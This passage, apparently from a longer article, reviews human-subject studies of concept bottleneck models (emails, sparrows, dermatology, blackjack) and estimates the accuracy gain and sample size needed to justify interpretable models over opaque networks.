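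Each study had four groups. One worked without help, one saw the model's predicted label, and one saw the label and the concepts used to predict it. The fourth group could also switch each concept on or off and see whether the label changed. The models used only six concepts each, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
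|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the differences between the three could be due to chance. Concepts did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. With sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people, while the label-only group did not. The concept groups scored three to four points higher than the label-only group, but that difference could also be due to chance.

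People were more likely to edit a concept when the model had it wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. They were correct on 88% of the photographs where they edited something and 79% of the others. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, but were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes than on the others.

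Correcting the email concepts probably couldn't have helped much. On the full test set, the email model was 92.3% accurate with its own concept predictions and about 93% accurate with the annotated ones. The sparrow model improved from 81.4% to 100%, partly because its concepts were annotated at the species level. When two of the researchers labeled the study's items separately, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

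Showing people wrong concepts may also do harm. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could not edit the concepts were less likely to accept a correct label when more of the concepts shown with it were wrong. People who could edit the concepts did not show this pattern.

### The people who never edited

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Excluding those 30 raises the sparrow group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. The 30 excluded people must have averaged about 77%.

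This comparison has a self-selection problem. Random assignment should make the groups similar, but dropping the least active third of one group leaves its more motivated members, while the label-only group keeps everyone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the email study.

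Their supplementary results weaken that reply. Excluding people who never edited raised the group's odds of a right answer, relative to the unaided group, by about a third for sparrows and about a quarter for emails. But editing had no measurable benefit on individual emails, so the increase in the email study probably reflects the kind of people who edited.

A fairer estimate compares everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they edited. In the sparrow study, people with editable concepts were one point more accurate than people with fixed concepts. If the option to edit made no difference to the 35% who ignored it, it added about 1.5 points for those who used it (1 / 0.65), though this difference could be due to chance.

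The sparrow study also lost participants unevenly before the analysis. Of the 196 people excluded for failing an attention check, 130 were in the unaided group. This probably left the unaided group unusually attentive and made the model's help look less useful than it was.

### How many concepts people can use

Earlier studies were smaller. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In one, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs. The seven who edited concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis.

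In the other experiment, 104 people, split into eight groups of 13, played blackjack. Seeing the concepts behind the model's suggested move improved their choices, but being able to edit those concepts didn't significantly improve them further. Furby and colleagues also cite a better result from a document recommender, where users' edits improved accuracy by 20% to 47%. People may be better at correcting a model of their own interests than a model of skin disease.

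A longer list of concepts makes the user's job harder. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes. With eight concepts to check, participants found 71.7% of those present and typically took 17 seconds per photograph. With 32 concepts, they found 56.8% and typically took 46 seconds. Most participants preferred explanations with eight to 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64.

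Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Koh's bird model has 112, and some of the bottlenecks that come closest to black-box accuracy have hundreds or thousands. Adding concepts can therefore reduce the accuracy lost when the model works alone, while making it harder for a person to recover the rest. People who saw the eight-concept explanations predicted the model's answer only slightly more often than people who saw example photographs instead, 64.8% against 60.0%.

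### What a team would have to gain

In Bogani's studies, everyone who received help saw a model that was right on eight of their ten items. The label-only group saw the bottleneck model's labels but not its concepts. The studies therefore measure the effect of showing people a model's concepts. They don't compare an interpretable model with a more accurate opaque one, which is the choice people face when interpretability reduces accuracy.

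The simplest way to estimate the gain needed is to assume that people accept every answer from the opaque network. On the bird data, a person working with a bottleneck model must then raise its accuracy to 82.5% to match the network. The table shows what share of the bottleneck model's errors the person must fix if they never change a right answer to a wrong one, and if they do so for 2% of the right answers.

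| Bird bottleneck | Accuracy alone | Points to regain | Errors to fix, none spoiled | Errors to fix, 2% spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 80.1% | 2.4 | 12% | 20% |
| Joint, passing on probabilities | 77.6% | 4.9 | 22% | 29% |
| Independent | 76.0% | 6.5 | 27% | 33% |

When Bogani's participants could edit the model's concepts, they were 83% accurate, compared with 80% for the model alone, so they made a net 15% fewer errors. The same reduction would make up for the 2.4-point loss but not the two larger ones. However, the bird model with the 2.4-point loss is the one that Koh's simulated corrections failed to improve.

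People don't accept every answer from an opaque model, however, so its extra accuracy helps them less than the table suggests. In the sparrow study, people who saw only the model's label were right on 85% of the photographs the model got right and, judging from their overall average, on roughly 55% of those it got wrong. Each additional right answer from the model therefore led to about 0.3 more right answers from the person. At that rate, using a model that is 2.4 points less accurate would lower people's accuracy by about 0.7 points, and using one that is 6.5 points less accurate would lower it by about 2.

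The concept groups were two to four points more accurate than the label-only groups. If that advantage is real and carries over to other tasks, it would be enough to offset either loss in accuracy. But people might rely more heavily on a network they knew was more accurate, and the team's loss would then move toward the full 2.4 or 6.5 points.

A direct test would randomly assign birders to work unaided, with the direct network's label, with a bottleneck's label, or with a bottleneck's label and concepts they could edit. The four groups would classify photographs drawn at random from the same set, so that each model made mistakes at its usual rate. The analysis would count everyone in their assigned group, even people who never edited a concept. The study would also record how long each person took.

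Such a test would have to be large. The number of answers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points at around 80% accuracy, is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.024² ≈ 4,400

That is 440 people per group if each classifies ten photographs, and more if some people are consistently better than others. The groups in the 2026 studies had 85 to 95 people each.
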